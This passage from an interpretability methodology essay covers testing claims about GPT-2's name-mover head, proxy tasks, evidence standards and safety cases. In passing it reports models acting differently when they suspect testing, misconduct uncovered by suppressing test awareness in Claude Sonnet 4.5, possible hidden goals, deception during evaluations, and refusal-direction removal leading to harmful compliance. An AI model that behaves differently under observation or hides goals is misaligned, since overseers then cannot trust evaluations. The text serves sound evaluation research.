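Suppose a researcher wants to claim that L9H9, a name mover in GPT-2 small, "moves the name to the output". Let x be the sentence about Mary and John, and let x′ be "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". In both sentences, the correct completion is the first name mentioned.

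Let a(x) be what the head writes at the last position. Let w with a name as its subscript be the direction that the model uses to score that name, and let S be the final rescaling factor. The estimand is the average, over a stated set of sentence pairs, of

D = (1/S)(a(x) − a(x′)) · (w_Mary − w_Anna).

The intervention replaces a(x) with a(x′) only on the direct route to the logits and holds S and all later components at their ordinary values. D is how much this reduces Mary's lead over Anna. If the head adds b logits to the right name in each sentence, Mary's logit falls by b and Anna's rises by b, so D is 2b. If the head carries only the position of the right name, D is zero.

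Once S is fixed, D does not depend on the other heads' contributions, because the last step is a weighted sum. The researcher therefore does not have to choose between the head's denoising and noising effects, which are very different. The intervention replaces the head's whole output on this route, so there is no learned direction to compare with a whole-activation reference.

D alone does not establish the claim. The table lists five assumptions and the wording that would remain if only that assumption's test failed.

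| Assumption | Test | Rival it excludes | Wording if the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head acts on the output directly | Compare D with the effect of a patch along all routes | It changes what later heads attend to | "L9H9 affects the answer through later components" |
| It carries only the right name | Measure the same effect for John and Paul, which should be near zero | It copies every name in the sentence | "L9H9 adds the sentence's names to the output" |
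| It reads the name from the sentence | Hold its attention fixed and change only what it reads at "Mary" | Earlier components had already brought the name to the last position | "L9H9 adds the name to the output" |
| Later components do not cancel its contribution | Remove the head and the components that respond to it, separately and together | Erasure | "L9H9 writes the name, but later components cancel it" |
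| The result holds across prompts | Use new names, new templates and both name orders, and report the spread | It does this only for some sentences | The same claim, limited to those sentences |

If all five tests succeed, the researcher can write that in GPT-2 small, on sentences of these forms, L9H9 copies the remaining name from the sentence and adds it to the output. The researcher can't call L9H9 *the* head that moves the name, because other heads also contribute in the intact model, or say that the model needs L9H9, because the backup heads can largely replace it. The report should add that these tests do not distinguish a head that copies names from one that copies any word it attends to.

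A test can also fail partially. If D is 2 logits for the right name and 0.5 for the repeated one, the head favors the right name but also copies the repeated one to some extent, so "mostly copies the right name" would be a fair claim. If D were 2 for both, the head would not help the model choose between the names. The researcher should set the cutoff before seeing the results, and preregister it if possible.

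A single patch supports a much weaker claim. According to Joshi and colleagues, patching head 9.6 (L9H6) supports the claim that intervening on it changes the model's behavior under the tested conditions. Even for that claim, a paper should report the direction of the patch and the corrupted prompt, since this head appears helpful under denoising and harmful under noising.

If a researcher wants to reuse an effect to predict what happens when an upstream head changes, Kadu and colleagues recommend measuring the four-point contrast and stating in advance how small it must be. Their own preregistered rule required every criterion to succeed, so one inconclusive test, the comparison with control heads, meant they could describe the whole result only as exploratory.

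### Does useful work need a reliance claim?

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, explains why the company's interpretability team moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now judges methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on current models that track progress toward a larger goal. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and felt that measures such as how well they reproduced activations taught it little about whether they were useful. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to generalize better to new kinds of data, but they mostly did not.

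The post's main example is Anthropic's suppression of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, but the suppression still revealed misconduct that the ordinary tests had missed.

This is a good argument when the claim is only about control. If an intervention reduces a behavior on new prompts without causing other problems, a developer can use it without knowing whether the model normally relies on the mechanism it changes. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature can remain useful for control even when its mechanistic interpretation fails. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, reply that someone still has to define what "works" means and check that the benchmark resembles real use.

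Joshi and colleagues go further, arguing that success on a proxy task supports conclusions about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail elsewhere. Their argument is strongest when developers cannot test the situation they care about, such as the behavior of a future model, and weaker when they can run the method directly in its intended use.

The Sonnet example also needs more than control, because its purpose was to learn what the model does when it does not suspect a test. The exclusion restriction applies again here, because the behavior has to come from awareness of the test and not from side effects of the intervention. The DeepMind team acknowledges that this is hard to verify.

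The post also allows proxy tasks that test understanding. For example, if a single direction mediates refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. A failed prediction would count against the claim, but a successful one also supports any other explanation that makes the same prediction.

### Ritual, exploration and the choice of variables

Disclosure could become a formality. Lin and Liu expect that some authors would write boilerplate, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigor. Economics gives some reason to worry, because researchers in many of the papers that Blandhol and colleagues surveyed named a local effect as their estimand without making sure that they had estimated it.

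For each assumption it makes, a paper should report a result that could have counted against that assumption. This matters most for reliance claims, because they require more assumptions than claims about only the effect of a patch.

Strict standards could also slow exploratory work. The DeepMind team suggests limiting open exploration to about two weeks, then looking for a task to validate the findings. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that the post's focus on impact already steers researchers away from the open-ended curiosity behind many important discoveries.

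Disclosure need not add much to this burden, because it applies only to claims. A researcher can still run exploratory experiments and report without it that ablating a head lowered accuracy on certain prompts. Lin and Liu exempt papers that avoid causal vocabulary, but authors could then avoid disclosure by dropping the word "causal" while still writing that a head "moves" or "stores" something.

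Unclear methods also make it harder to reconcile conflicting results. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

Another objection is that the analyst partly chooses the variables. To measure the effect of "truthfulness", the analyst first has to decide what counts as truthful. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán similarly argued in 2016 that obesity's effect on mortality is not well defined until the researcher specifies how people's weight would change, because exercise and surgery may affect health differently.

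Joshi and colleagues describe a feature that seems to represent honesty. If the honest answers in the researcher's examples are also more formal, the feature could equally represent formality. They suggest reporting the feature with its label and the examples that support that label. Other researchers can then dispute the label or try examples in which honesty and formality vary separately. This ambiguity mainly affects claims about which concept a feature represents. It affects the claim about L9H9 less because the score of "Mary" needs no interpretation, although treating a single head as the unit of analysis is still a choice.

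### How much evidence does each use need?

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence that an autoencoder feature plays a role in a mechanism. A behavioral change without adequate controls is weak evidence, and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect is moderate evidence. Stronger evidence includes tests of alternative pathways. These grades correspond roughly to four uses.

| Use | What the user needs to know | What to report |
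|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Whether the component is worth studying | The effect, the settings and how much else the researcher tried |
| Debugging | Whether a change fixes the fault safely | Results on new prompts, side effects and a comparison with simpler fixes |
| Safety case | Whether the stated reason for safety will hold in untested situations | A test of each assumption, the remaining rivals and what happens if an assumption is false |
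| Regulatory filing | Whether an outsider can check the claim | The evidence for a safety case, plus replication and results under other reasonable settings |

Debugging sometimes requires knowing only part of a mechanism. To repair a model that complies with coded harmful requests, a developer has to know whether the model still represents the harm, but doesn't have to identify every attention head involved. Joshi and colleagues similarly suggest that steering may require only the right group of directions, while editing knowledge requires separating the individual directions.

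A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes mechanistic evidence as one type these arguments can use, but lists far fewer sources for it than for behavioral testing. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, judged that the company's earlier models probably lacked dangerous hidden goals, mainly because the company had seen no warning signs in their use. It was "further reassured" by a limited amount of interpretability work. Moderate evidence is acceptable here because the argument would hold without it, but an argument that depended on a reliance claim would need much stronger evidence.

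Outside reviewers may also check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. A reviewer could check the evidence for a claim about a circuit in the same way, although METR's review was not about interpretability.

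CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, calls the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test advanced models. Companies that sign the code must use testing methods that minimize deception by the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Before the code existed, Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed that evaluations for EU regulators be internally and externally valid, reproducible and portable.

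A developer can meet much of this with behavioral tests and no claim about mechanisms. But a developer that suppresses a model's suspicion that it is being tested, then reports the result as how the model behaves outside tests, assumes that the intervention changed behavior only by reducing suspicion. The filing should state that assumption and how the developer tested it. It should also show whether the result holds for other reasonable intervention directions and strengths, as a specification curve would.
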